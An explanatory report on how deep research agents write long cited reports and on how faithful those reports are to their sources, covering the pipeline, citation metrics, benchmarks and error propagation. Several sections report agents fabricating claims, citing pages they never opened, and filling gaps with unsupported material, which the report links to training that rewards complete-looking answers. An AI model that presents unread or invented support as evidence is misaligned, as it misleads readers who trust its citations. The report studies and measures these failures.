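# Faithfulness of deep research agents that write long cited reports

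## How a deep research agent turns a question into a cited report

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans how to investigate it, runs many web searches, reads pages and writes a long report with citations, without a person steering each step. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all offered such a mode in October 2026, according to TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026). A run usually takes several minutes and can take most of an hour. Companies sell the feature for work that would otherwise take a person hours, such as competitor analysis, due diligence and literature review.

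A citation in a deep research report implies that the linked page supports the sentence beside it, but this is not guaranteed. OpenAI conceded in its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), that its system could invent facts, draw wrong inferences and fail to convey uncertainty. *Faithfulness* is the agreement between a report and its sources, whether or not those sources are right. A report can become unfaithful at any point between the question and the finished text.

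### From STORM to the current products

A language model on its own can only use what it learned in training. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. *Deep Research*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes the model's role in RAG as passive, since it works with whatever documents it is given. In what the survey calls deep search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Deep research adds a long, structured report at the end.

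The best-known academic precursor is STORM, which Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024. STORM wrote Wikipedia-style articles from scratch. It collected perspectives on a topic from existing articles on similar topics, then simulated conversations in which a "writer" asked questions and an "expert" answered them using web search results. It built an outline from these conversations, then used the outline to write the article section by section, with citations.

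Google put the idea into a mass-market product on 11 December 2024. In *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) said that the user approved a research plan, then the system searched repeatedly and returned a report with links after a few minutes. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 and Perplexity on 14 February. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, thought the three products did effectively the same thing. According to United Nations University's *Deep Research Revolutionizing Information Synthesis with AI*, xAI followed with Grok 3 three days after Perplexity. Anthropic launched its version, Research, in April with *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), and later added a mode that can work for up to 45 minutes.

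Deep research products have kept their names while the models behind them have changed. Gemini Deep Research started on Gemini 1.5 Pro. By April 2026 Google was offering developers two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes as a fast one for interactive use and a slower one, Max, for exhaustive reports. ChatGPT's deep research ran on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models until February 2026, when it moved to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. In September 2026 OpenAI extended the feature to ChatGPT Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks, where users can redirect the research while it runs. The entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) does not name the model. Both companies have newer general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which was announced in November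 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). An error rate for "ChatGPT deep research" or "Gemini Deep Research" therefore depends on when it was measured as well as on the product.

### The steps

**Planning.** The agent breaks the question into parts. Zhang and colleagues define a plan as an ordered list of subgoals that the model produces before it retrieves anything. Some products show the plan to the user first. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also ask clarifying questions, and the user can edit the plan before the run begins.

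**Searching.** For each subgoal, the agent writes one or more queries. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the queries for subgoal sᵢ depend on the whole plan, sᵢ and E, the evidence so far. Research differs from a batch of searches written in advance because the queries depend on E, so each search-and-read step, or *search hop*, can change the next. A search typically returns a list of titles and web addresses, each with a *snippet*, a few lines of text from the page.

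**Fetching.** The agent opens some of the search results and receives the text of each page. Fetching is a separate action from searching, and it can fail, for instance when a site blocks automated visitors. OpenAI's launch page includes part of a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, for a question about which nano-compound a certain 2012 journal article studied. The answer was only a word or two long, but the visible part of the trajectory contains nine searches and ten page visits, with comments about a page that the agent suspected was blocking it.

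**Taking notes.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. A long run can fill it, so agents often keep extracts or summaries instead of whole pages. Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) describe a small system that works this way in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*. Its search tool queries a collection of two billion web pages, one model reorders the results by relevance, and another summarizes the best ones. The summarizer is instructed to put an identifier such as "#ab12" after each piece of information to show which page it came from. The agent that writes the answer receives these summaries, not the full pages.

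**Outlining and writing.** Once the agent has enough material, or runs out of time, it arranges its notes into sections and writes the report. Some systems then revise the draft. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* mentions several passes of self-critique to improve "clarity and detail". This kind of revision is different from checking the draft against its sources, and making a sentence clearer can also make it less faithful to its source.

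Yamada and colleagues' system attaches citations by carrying page identifiers from the summaries into the answer. An identifier can still end up beside a sentence whose meaning changed between the summary and the answer. Other systems use a separate component to search for documents that match the text after it is written. This component can find a page on the right subject that does not contain the claim.

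### One agent or several

Descriptions of deep research agents name several roles, and one model can fill all of them. A planner breaks the question into parts, a searcher writes queries and chooses among the results, and a researcher reads pages and takes notes. An orchestrator directs the others and usually writes the final report.

OpenAI's original system was close to that. The company trained a single model on hard browsing and reasoning problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model learned to plan, search and backtrack within one trajectory. Yamada and colleagues' system also has a single research agent, which uses the reranking and summarizing models as tools. It averaged about one search per question, which is low by commercial standards.

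In Anthropic's Research feature, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyzes the request, chooses a strategy and launches several *subagents* that each search one part of the problem in parallel. Another subagent handles citations. Each search subagent has its own context window, so together they can read far more than would fit in one model's context window. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the plan might otherwise be lost when the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens.

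Google's design is between the two. A planner decides which sub-tasks can run in parallel and which must wait, and it shares a record of the work with the models that carry them out. Google pairs a one-million-token context window with a system that can retrieve earlier material.

Teams of agents are faster and cover more material than a single agent, but at every handoff one agent relies on another's summary. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through an orchestrator. A single agent avoids those handoffs, but on a long enough task it has to summarize its own earlier reading and rely on that summary in much the same way.

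### Four ways to be right or wrong

Suppose an agent has written a short report on an invented town that closed its High Street to cars. It retrieved four sources: the council's evaluation (A), a newspaper article (B), a university air-quality study (C) and a survey of shopkeepers (D). The report makes ten claims that all need a citation.

| | Claim | Cited source | Does the cited source support it? | Does any retrieved source support it? | True? |
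|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The street closed to cars in May 2022 | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Daily visitors rose from 8,000 to 10,000 | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The scheme cost £1.2 million | B | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Nitrogen dioxide fell by 18% | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Shop takings rose in the first year | D, B | D yes, B no | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Most shopkeepers now favor the closure | A | No | Yes (D) | Yes |
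| 7 | The closure caused the fall in nitrogen dioxide | C | No | No | No |
| 8 | Buses on the ring road take four minutes longer | A | No | No | Yes |
| 9 | The council plans to close two more streets | None | No citation | Yes (A) | Yes |
| 10 | Delivery vans may enter before 10 a.m. | A, B | Both | Yes | Yes |

Claim 3 is false but still faithful to its source, because the newspaper misprinted a cost of £2.1 million and the agent copied the figure correctly. Claim 8 is true, and the bus company's timetables would confirm it, but the agent never opened them. The claim is unfaithful because nothing the agent retrieved supports it, which makes it a *fabrication*. Claim 6 is a *misattribution* because it cites the council when the support is in the shopkeepers' survey. A hurried reader will miss the error in claim 7. The university study did find an 18% fall, but it could not separate the effect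 of the closure from that of a new fleet of electric buses, which turned out to be the main cause.

Eight of the ten claims agree with something the agent retrieved, so faithfulness is 80%. *Factual accuracy*, the share of claims that are true, is also 80%. Claims 7 and 8 are unfaithful, and claims 3 and 7 are false. A reader couldn't tell from the two percentages alone that only claim 7 fails on both measures.

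*Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources actually support. The cited sources support claims 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, so recall is 6/10, or 60%. Claim 9 counts against recall because it has no citation, although the council's evaluation would have supported it. *Citation precision* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim they accompany. The report contains eleven citations, since claims 5 and 10 have two each. The source supports the claim for seven of them, so precision is 7/11, or 64%.

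Precision can rise without any change in recall. If the agent deleted the citations on claims 6, 7 and 8 and left the sentences alone, precision would rise to 7/8, or 88%, while recall stayed at 60%. The report would be no more faithful than before, so a high precision figure is hard to interpret without the recall figure.

The labels also vary between studies, and some call precision "citation accuracy". Yamada and colleagues report a "citation error rate" of 6% before they tuned their model and 9% after. This is the share of answers with wrongly formatted citation markers, so it doesn't count correctly formatted markers that cite the wrong page. Their "factuality" score compares answers with key points from pages that search-engine users had clicked on, which may not be the pages the agent cited.

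Checking every claim against its source by hand is slow, so many studies use a *language-model judge*. This is a language model that receives a claim, the text of the cited source and grading instructions, and returns a verdict such as "supported" or "not supported". The resulting figures are reliable only to the extent that the judge agrees with careful human readers, which researchers have to test separately.

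### Why length makes it harder

A chatbot's one-paragraph answer might make five claims based on three pages. A deep research report can draw on hundreds of pages, far more than anyone would keep in view while writing, and its claims are rewritten more times. In a team design, a subagent may record a fact from a page in its notes, and the orchestrator may then put it in a draft that is later revised. Each rewrite can drop a qualifier or merge two findings into one.

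The more claims a report makes, the more likely it is to contain an unfaithful one, even if the agent is rarely wrong. Suppose each claim independently has a 98% chance of being faithful. A five-claim paragraph is then entirely faithful about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a 100-claim report only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), with two unfaithful claims on average. Real errors are not independent, since one misread page can affect several sentences. At the same average error rate, this makes an entirely faithful report more likely than 13%, but reports that do contain errors have more of them on average.

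Checking also takes longer. A reader who spends two minutes on each claim can verify the paragraph in ten minutes but needs more than three hours for the report. For one of its launch examples, a question about how glassy polymers absorb mixed gases, OpenAI estimated the time saved at four hours.

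## How early findings and early errors shape later searches

An agent's searches depend on its earlier findings, so an early mistake can affect much of what follows. A simple way to estimate the effect is to multiply the probabilities that each step goes right. If a task takes ten necessary steps and each has a 95% chance of going right, the chance that all ten go right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty steps, it is about 36%.

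This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects them and that every step is necessary. Research reports don't fit these assumptions well. Errors are often linked, and correcting them changes the result a lot. An agent that corrected half of its errors would in effect be 97.5% reliable at each step, and would complete ten steps without an uncorrected error 78% of the time.

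A report also branches into separate lines of research. Suppose the first of the ten steps interprets the question, and the other nine form three lines of three steps each. An error in the first step spoils all three lines, but an error within one line affects only that line. Each line depends on four steps, so the probability that it is right is 0.95⁴, or 81%. On average, about four-fifths of the report is sound, although the chance that all of it is sound is still 60%.

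The damage an error does depends on where it occurs, whether later steps build on it, and whether the agent repairs it. Most of the evidence comes from questions with one short answer, because a mistaken step is easier to identify there than in a report.

### Committing too early

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues and add up the points. One clue was the year the losing player turned professional. The agent settled early on the final of the 2021 UK Championship, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, without checking it against all the clues. It then found that Zhao had turned professional in 2016 and treated the clue as satisfied, although Zhao had won the match. It also ran several more searches on the referee's career, which was reasonable to check but couldn't help while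 the agent was looking at the wrong match.

The case comes from 2,790 runs that the team produced with three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts, with help from language models, marked the stretches in which an agent adopted or relied on an unsupported judgment. They found at least one in 97.3% of the failed runs and in 36.9% of the successful ones, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the research was sound. Only 2.9% of the stretches devoted to searching contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those in which the agent chose between candidates or committed to one. Part of this gap comes from the definition of an error, which included unsupported commitments but not failed searches. In failed runs, the first error tended to come near the beginning or the end.

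Early choices cause a larger share of failures on some tasks than on others. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, labeled failed runs by the earliest stage at which the failure became unrecoverable. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, began while the agent was still looking for a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a set of more varied assistant tasks. The team also ran each question five times and compared the search queries on a scale where 1 means identical. On BrowseComp, similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third, while on GAIA it stayed above 0.54. An agent's first direction seems to depend partly on chance when the clues leave many directions open.

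Agents on BrowseComp did best when they investigated specific candidates and changed direction often. Agents that investigated specific candidates but seldom changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, and those that changed direction often without investigating specific candidates succeeded 26% of the time.

The BrowseComp figure probably overstates the problem for reports, because a report rarely depends on one hidden fact. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists two versions of the problem that do occur in reports: agents rely on early or prominent sources without reconciling them with others that disagree, and they drift from the original question as material accumulates.

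### DeepHalluBench

DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that first appeared in January 2026 and has changed since, is the most detailed attempt to follow errors through whole trajectories. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used it to audit agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. Only the Salesforce agent is open-source. The commercial products don't provide structured logs at a reasonable cost, so the team wrote software to extract the visible plans, searches and summaries from their web interfaces. The software rebuilt each run as repeated loops of planning, searching and summarizing, and the researchers checked the result against the original pages. A rebuilt trajectory contains only what the company displays, and Grok displays no planning.

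A language model then split each question into separate requirements, each plan into single actions, and each summary and report into single claims. Zhan and colleagues used these parts to define four types of error.

*Grounding* errors are claims that the sources don't support:

grounding = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims

An automatic checker first checks each claim in the final report against the pages it cites. If those pages don't support the claim, the checker searches everything else the agent retrieved to determine whether the claim was misattributed or fabricated. It checks claims in the intermediate summaries against everything the agent retrieved, and also accepts reasonable inferences from earlier, supported claims.

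*Intent* errors occur when the agent misreads the question or ignores part of it, for example by forgetting that the user wanted only full-time jobs:

intent = (deviating actions ÷ all actions) + (neglected requirements ÷ all requirements)

*Noise-induced* errors occur when the agent retrieves useful evidence and doesn't use it. The method groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. Every ignored cluster then receives a penalty:

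penalty = passages in the cluster × lower-ranked clusters that the agent used ÷ the cluster's rank

If the agent ignores a cluster of four passages ranked second for relevance but uses three less relevant clusters, the penalty is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. The final score is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum.

*Propagation* errors are planned actions that look reasonable but build on an earlier false claim:

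propagation = propagated actions ÷ all actions

Zhan and colleagues chose their 100 questions to provoke errors. They ran two open-source agents on 322 candidates from existing benchmarks and kept the 75 with the worst average scores. They then altered 25 short-answer questions to make them unanswerable. Half of the final questions call for a report and half for a short answer.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (0 to 1) | Deviating actions | Neglected requirements | Propagated actions |
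|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Fabrications made up about 10 to 15% of claims and misattributions 7 to 21%. No agent did best on every measure. OpenAI's agent misattributed the fewest claims but fabricated more than any other except Grok. Salesforce's agent neglected the least evidence but ignored the most requirements. The questions were unusually hard, and the claims include those in the agents' intermediate summaries, so these rates don't describe ordinary reports.

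The checker was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a test based on Wikipedia, and on 87.3% in SciFact-Open, a test based on scientific abstracts. Those error rates of about 5% and 13% are large compared with fabrication rates of 10 to 15%, so a gap of a few points between two agents means little. Two annotators checked the rest of the method on 20 other trajectories. They found problems in 71% of the items at first and in about 4% after the team revised its instructions to the evaluator. The final figure may be too low, because the team revised the instructions using those same trajectories.

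### The domino effect

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which early errors cause later ones, but they found that only 0.2 to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier false claim. The trajectories the annotators audited averaged about 155 actions. At that length, these rates would mean between one such action every three runs and nearly three per run.

The evidence for the domino effect comes from a separate analysis of Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, the only products that show enough of their intermediate work. The researchers mapped the errors in each trajectory and linked two errors if the later one was a claim that followed logically from the earlier one or an action that relied on it. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the trajectory.

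The two findings are compatible because the propagation rate covers only actions, while the map also links false claims to each other. For example, an agent that invents a figure in its notes and repeats it in the report adds a link to the map without making a misguided search.

But the 57% is weak evidence that early errors are especially dangerous. The source of a chain of errors has to come before its consequences, so sources would tend to fall early even if errors occurred at random. If two errors land at random points in a run, the earlier one has about a 56% chance of being in the first third (1 − (2/3)²). Linked errors may also both come from the same misread page, rather than one causing the other. The pattern also differs between agents. In Salesforce's agent, more than 40% of errors came in the last third of the run, when they had little left to influence.

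The evidence that early fabrications affect the outcome is somewhat better. Zhan and colleagues had a language model look for the earliest step that caused each wrong answer to the 50 short-answer questions. For most agents, the step it chose was usually a fabrication in an intermediate summary.

### Early and repeated evidence

Early findings can distort a report even when they are correct. Zhan and colleagues counted the retrieved passages that agents used at each stage and found that the number dropped steeply later in the run. Agents also tended to neglect relevant evidence more often as the run went on, even when the later search results were better. They call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that agents may stop attending to new material once their initial findings fill the context window. Some of the drop could be harmless, because late searches often serve to confirm what the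 agent already has, and a page that only confirms a known fact may not lead to a new claim.

The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a better model, GPT-5, in Salesforce's agent. The agent's measure of early use barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.4%. The test covered one agent and 20 questions, and both models are now old.

Agents also favored evidence that appeared in many passages. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones, and all six agents ignored a larger share of the small ones. Zhan and colleagues call this "Homogeneity Bias". Their counting method may produce some of the gap, because it counts a cluster as used if the agent used any one of its passages. If every passage had a 10% chance of use, an agent with no preference would ignore 90% of single-passage clusters but only 66% of those with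 four passages (0.9⁴).

The effect on a report is the same whatever the cause. Suppose ten websites copy a newspaper's misprinted figure, and the correct figure appears only in the council's accounts. The agent is more likely to use the misprint, which looks well supported because ten sites repeat it.

### Questions without an answer

An agent that has settled on a candidate answer must be able to drop it, and sometimes to conclude that nothing fits. DeepHalluBench tests this with 25 altered questions. The researchers changed a detail in each, such as a date or a quantity, and confirmed by hand that no answer met every condition, so the correct response was to say that none did. They ran every short-answer question twice and gave credit if either run was correct.

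| Agent | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions | All short-answer questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 60% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce's agent looks best on the unanswerable questions, but it rejected 80% of all questions and answered none of the answerable ones correctly. Gemini sometimes reported that there was no answer, but only for questions that had one. With 25 questions of each kind, one question changes a score by four percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, no agent was good at both finding an answer and recognizing when none existed.

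### Errors in a chain of agents

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors only accumulate along a chain of agents, making each answer worse than the last. It used 500 chains of two or three language models writing about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first model answered a question, and each later one received the question and all the earlier answers and wrote a new version. The models did not search the web.

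In the three-model chains, a hallucination score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. The researchers also tracked individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected the error in 35% of these transitions, weakened it in 19%, left it unchanged in 21%, made it worse in 7%, and deleted the claim in 11%. In another 4%, it spoiled or removed something that had been correct, which may explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved.

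The main experiment can't separate the benefit of revision from differences between the models. Judging by the scores, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, and LLaMA had the lowest hallucination score of the three. When the order varied, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 on its own scored about 0.417, so revision seems to help, but much of the improvement depends on which model writes last.

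These chains also had more favorable conditions than a typical team of research agents. Every model received the complete earlier answers, whereas an orchestrator often receives only notes, and passing notes between agents can add errors.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Agents often recover from mistakes they can see. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop software. The agents repaired 54.8% of errors in a set of browser and desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks, in a median of three. Newer models may repair more of their errors. In the first set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. But partial repair was of little use. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18% when they fixed some and 21% when they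 fixed none.

Many of these errors are easy to notice. An agent that types an airport code into the wrong box, for example, can see on the next screen that something is wrong. A false sentence in an agent's notes gives no such signal, and the next search may still return plausible results. The agent may not find the error by thinking again, either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse.

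Search results can supply that outside feedback, but agents often fail to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on question-answering tasks. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

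These figures make agents look worse than they are, since the sample contains only failures. A run in which the agent noticed its mistake and recovered would probably have succeeded and been left out. The annotator also had instructions to find the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which favors early positions. Still, the study shows that failed runs often contain the information needed to prevent the failure.

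A second model asked to find the original mistake usually misses it. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave several language models complete trajectories and asked them to mark the errors. With simple instructions, the models identified the first error in 10 to 16% of cases. The team's own method, which lists the agent's claims and traces which later steps depend on them, identified it in at most 24%. In the snooker case, most of the simpler checkers noticed that the agent had confused the winner with the loser, but missed that it had done so because it settled on a match too early.

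An agent can also delay committing to a direction. Zhou and colleagues built a system that proposes up to five directions, searches each one separately and compares the evidence before choosing. On a small set of BrowseComp questions, it raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from searching more than once. On ResearchRubrics, which grades longer research answers against a rubric, the system scored 0.9 to 4.9 points higher than a single run, depending on the model.

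## Citing pages that were never read or do not exist

A deep research agent can cite a page it hasn't read, and the link in the report looks the same as if it had. The agent may have tried to open the page and failed, or seen only a few lines of it in the search results, and occasionally the page never existed.

### When a fetch fails

When software requests a web page, the server replies with a status code and usually some text. A code of 404 means the page doesn't exist, 403 means the server refuses access, and 200 means success. An agent can easily recognize the first two, but many servers send a 200 with content other than the requested page.

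| Problem | What the agent receives | How a claim about the page can still reach the report |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | A refusal, or a test to prove that the visitor is human | The agent falls back on the snippet from the search results |
| Paywall | The title and the abstract or opening paragraphs | The abstract gives the main result without its limitations |
| Dead link | An error message, or the site's homepage | The agent relies on another site's description, or on what the model learned in training |
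| Unsupported format, such as video | An error message, or the title and caption | The agent guesses the content from the title |
| Page that loads its text with scripts | Menus and a footer, without the article | The menus confirm the topic, and the agent fills in the rest |
| Truncated text | Part of the page | The agent treats the part as the whole |

For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), Zhang requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program that downloads pages without running their scripts. About 60% returned a 200 status code, but a language model judged that 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because a second model that rechecked a sample found fewer failures than the first.

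The most relevant group contained 4,795 pages cited in ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of cited answers to experts' questions. Servers refused access to 25.7% of them. Another 52.1% returned a success code (HTTP 200), but almost a quarter of those responses were unusable, so the program obtained the main content of only about 40% of the cited pages. Some of the pages had disappeared since 2023, so an agent working from fresh search results would find fewer dead links. The refusal rate also depends on the software and where it runs, so commercial agents may do better or worse.

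Some cited pages returned HTTP status 200, the code for success, but served a refusal or a test to check that the visitor was human. Four sites (Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) produced 67% of these responses. The last three publish academic journals, which a careful report should use.

Loading pages in a full browser, which runs their scripts, recovered the content of 75% of the pages that had arrived as empty frames. But it took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple download, which is a substantial delay for an agent that reads hundreds of pages.

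Language models can't reliably detect unusable pages, so an agent without a separate check will sometimes take notes on a navigation menu. When Zhang asked Qwen3-32B to classify what the server had sent, the model identified only half of the unusable pages and labeled most of the empty frames as content. A simple rule caught 79% with about the same number of false alarms. It flagged very short texts, redirects to the homepage, and pages that resembled the site's response to a made-up address.

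People who audit citations can also mistake an unusable response for the cited page. Zhang downloaded the ExpertQA sources again to see whether they still supported the claims they had supported in 2023. When Zhang counted every response with HTTP status 200 as the page, 21.9% of the citations seemed to have lost their support. Excluding the unusable responses reduced the figure to 5.8%. Auditors who skip this step may blame an agent for pages that their own software failed to read.

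### How often agents meet these failures

Yu and colleagues counted failures in the trajectories of MiroThinker-30B, an open model, on four sets of short-answer questions. Sites blocked the agent in 1,127 of its 19,574 steps, or 5.8%, with rates ranging from 0.7% on GAIA to 8.4% on BrowseComp. The agent encountered a missing page in only 42 steps and a format it couldn't read in 87. The 19,574 steps include searches and other actions, so the share of page visits that failed must be higher.

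The agent also failed to open pages that were available. In one run it said it would open a page on a US Navy history site, but then typed the address into the search engine. This was a common kind of mismatch between tool and task, an error that accounted for 13% of all steps.

After a failed fetch, an agent can avoid making an unfaithful claim by trying another source or admitting the gap in its report. Yu and colleagues note that agents often recovered and completed the task. But report-writing agents also fill gaps with unsupported material. The team ran two open-source systems on 100 report-writing tasks each and used GPT-5 to judge the trajectories. They found content with weak support in the retrieved sources in 25 of Open Deep Research's runs and 80 of Step Deep Research's. This commonly happened when the task called for a complicated structure and the agent had too little evidence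 to fill it, so the model drew on its training instead. Training that rewards complete-looking answers may encourage this.

These counts don't show how many of the gaps began with a failed fetch. The two systems also used different models, GPT-5 and Step-3.5-Flash, so the difference in their counts may have little to do with how they search.

### Citing from a snippet

An agent can also decide not to open a page because the snippet seems to contain what it needs. In the earlier example of the High Street closure, suppose the snippet for the university study reads "nitrogen dioxide fell by 18% after the closure". The agent can correctly cite the study for the 18% figure. But the passage about the new electric buses is further down the page, so an agent that has read only the snippet could easily conclude that the closure caused the fall.

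Yu and colleagues count reliance on snippets as an error when the agent keeps searching or gives up instead of opening a source. They found this error in 34 of MiroThinker's 403 runs and 38 of GPT-5-mini's, about half of them on BrowseComp. The figures understate how often agents rely on snippets, because a run that found the right answer in a snippet would usually count as a success.

For reports, the best evidence comes from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett's *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They mainly studied how reports overstate their evidence, but they also counted how many of the cited links each system had opened. They gave 125 research questions from four benchmarks to seven systems, including the open research agents QUEST and DR Tulu. The GPT and Claude models used their companies' web search tools for developers, so the results don't directly describe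 the research modes in ChatGPT and Claude.

| System | Cited links | Links opened | Share opened | Range across the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 594 | 341 | 57% | 29–74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,574 | 395 | 25% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,233 | 173 | 14% | 9–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,303 | 67 | 2.0% | 1.1–3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3,060 | 36 | 1.2% | 0.2–2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 2,120 | 5 | 0.2% | 0–0.5% |

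The seventh system, Gemini Deep Research, doesn't reveal its browsing steps.

Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. On the largest benchmark, 45 of its 65 reports cited only pages it had never opened.

The Claude figures are less clear because Anthropic's search tool sends page content to the model in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't see how much text came with each search result. The 1 to 2% includes only the cited pages that the models separately fetched in full, and they may have received a good deal of text from the others in the search results.

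QUEST's high figure is also misleading, because QUEST never receives the full pages it visits. A second model reads each page and returns a short summary and selected evidence, both tailored to the goal QUEST set for the visit. If the goal is to find evidence that a treatment works, the extract may leave out the paragraph about patients who got worse.

An agent may overstate its evidence even when it has the whole source. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages the models had cited, the models overstated their evidence only modestly less often, unless the prompt also told them to keep their conclusions within what the sources showed.

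Citation recall and precision don't measure whether the agent read the page, because they compare the claim with the cited page and not with the text the agent received. If an agent writes a sentence from memory and cites a promising search result without opening it, the citation counts as correct if the page happens to support the sentence. The same method produces a misattribution when the page doesn't support it.

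### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the cited pages exist. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classified an address as *live* if it worked, *stale* if it failed but the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and *hallucinated* if it failed and the archive had no copy.

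The main comparison used answers to 100 research tasks in English and Chinese, which another team had collected in 2025.

| System | Links checked | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 models with search | 4,042 | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |
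| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |

Gemini's deep research agent produced about 113 links per task, and around 15 of them were hallucinated in a typical report. OpenAI's agent produced about 41, of which one or two were hallucinated.

The two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that answered using search. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may compound over many steps of retrieval and writing. But Google's Gemini agent supplied 73% of the deep research links, so the 10.7% mostly describes one product. Google's agent did worse than Google's search models, while OpenAI's agent did better than OpenAI's search models, so these results can't show that deep research makes hallucinated links more common.

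The difference may come from how each system handles web addresses. A model that writes an address from memory can combine parts of real ones into a plausible one that doesn't exist. Letting the model cite only addresses it has visited prevents this. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent had some restriction of this kind, but they couldn't inspect either product to check.

### What the archive can and can't show

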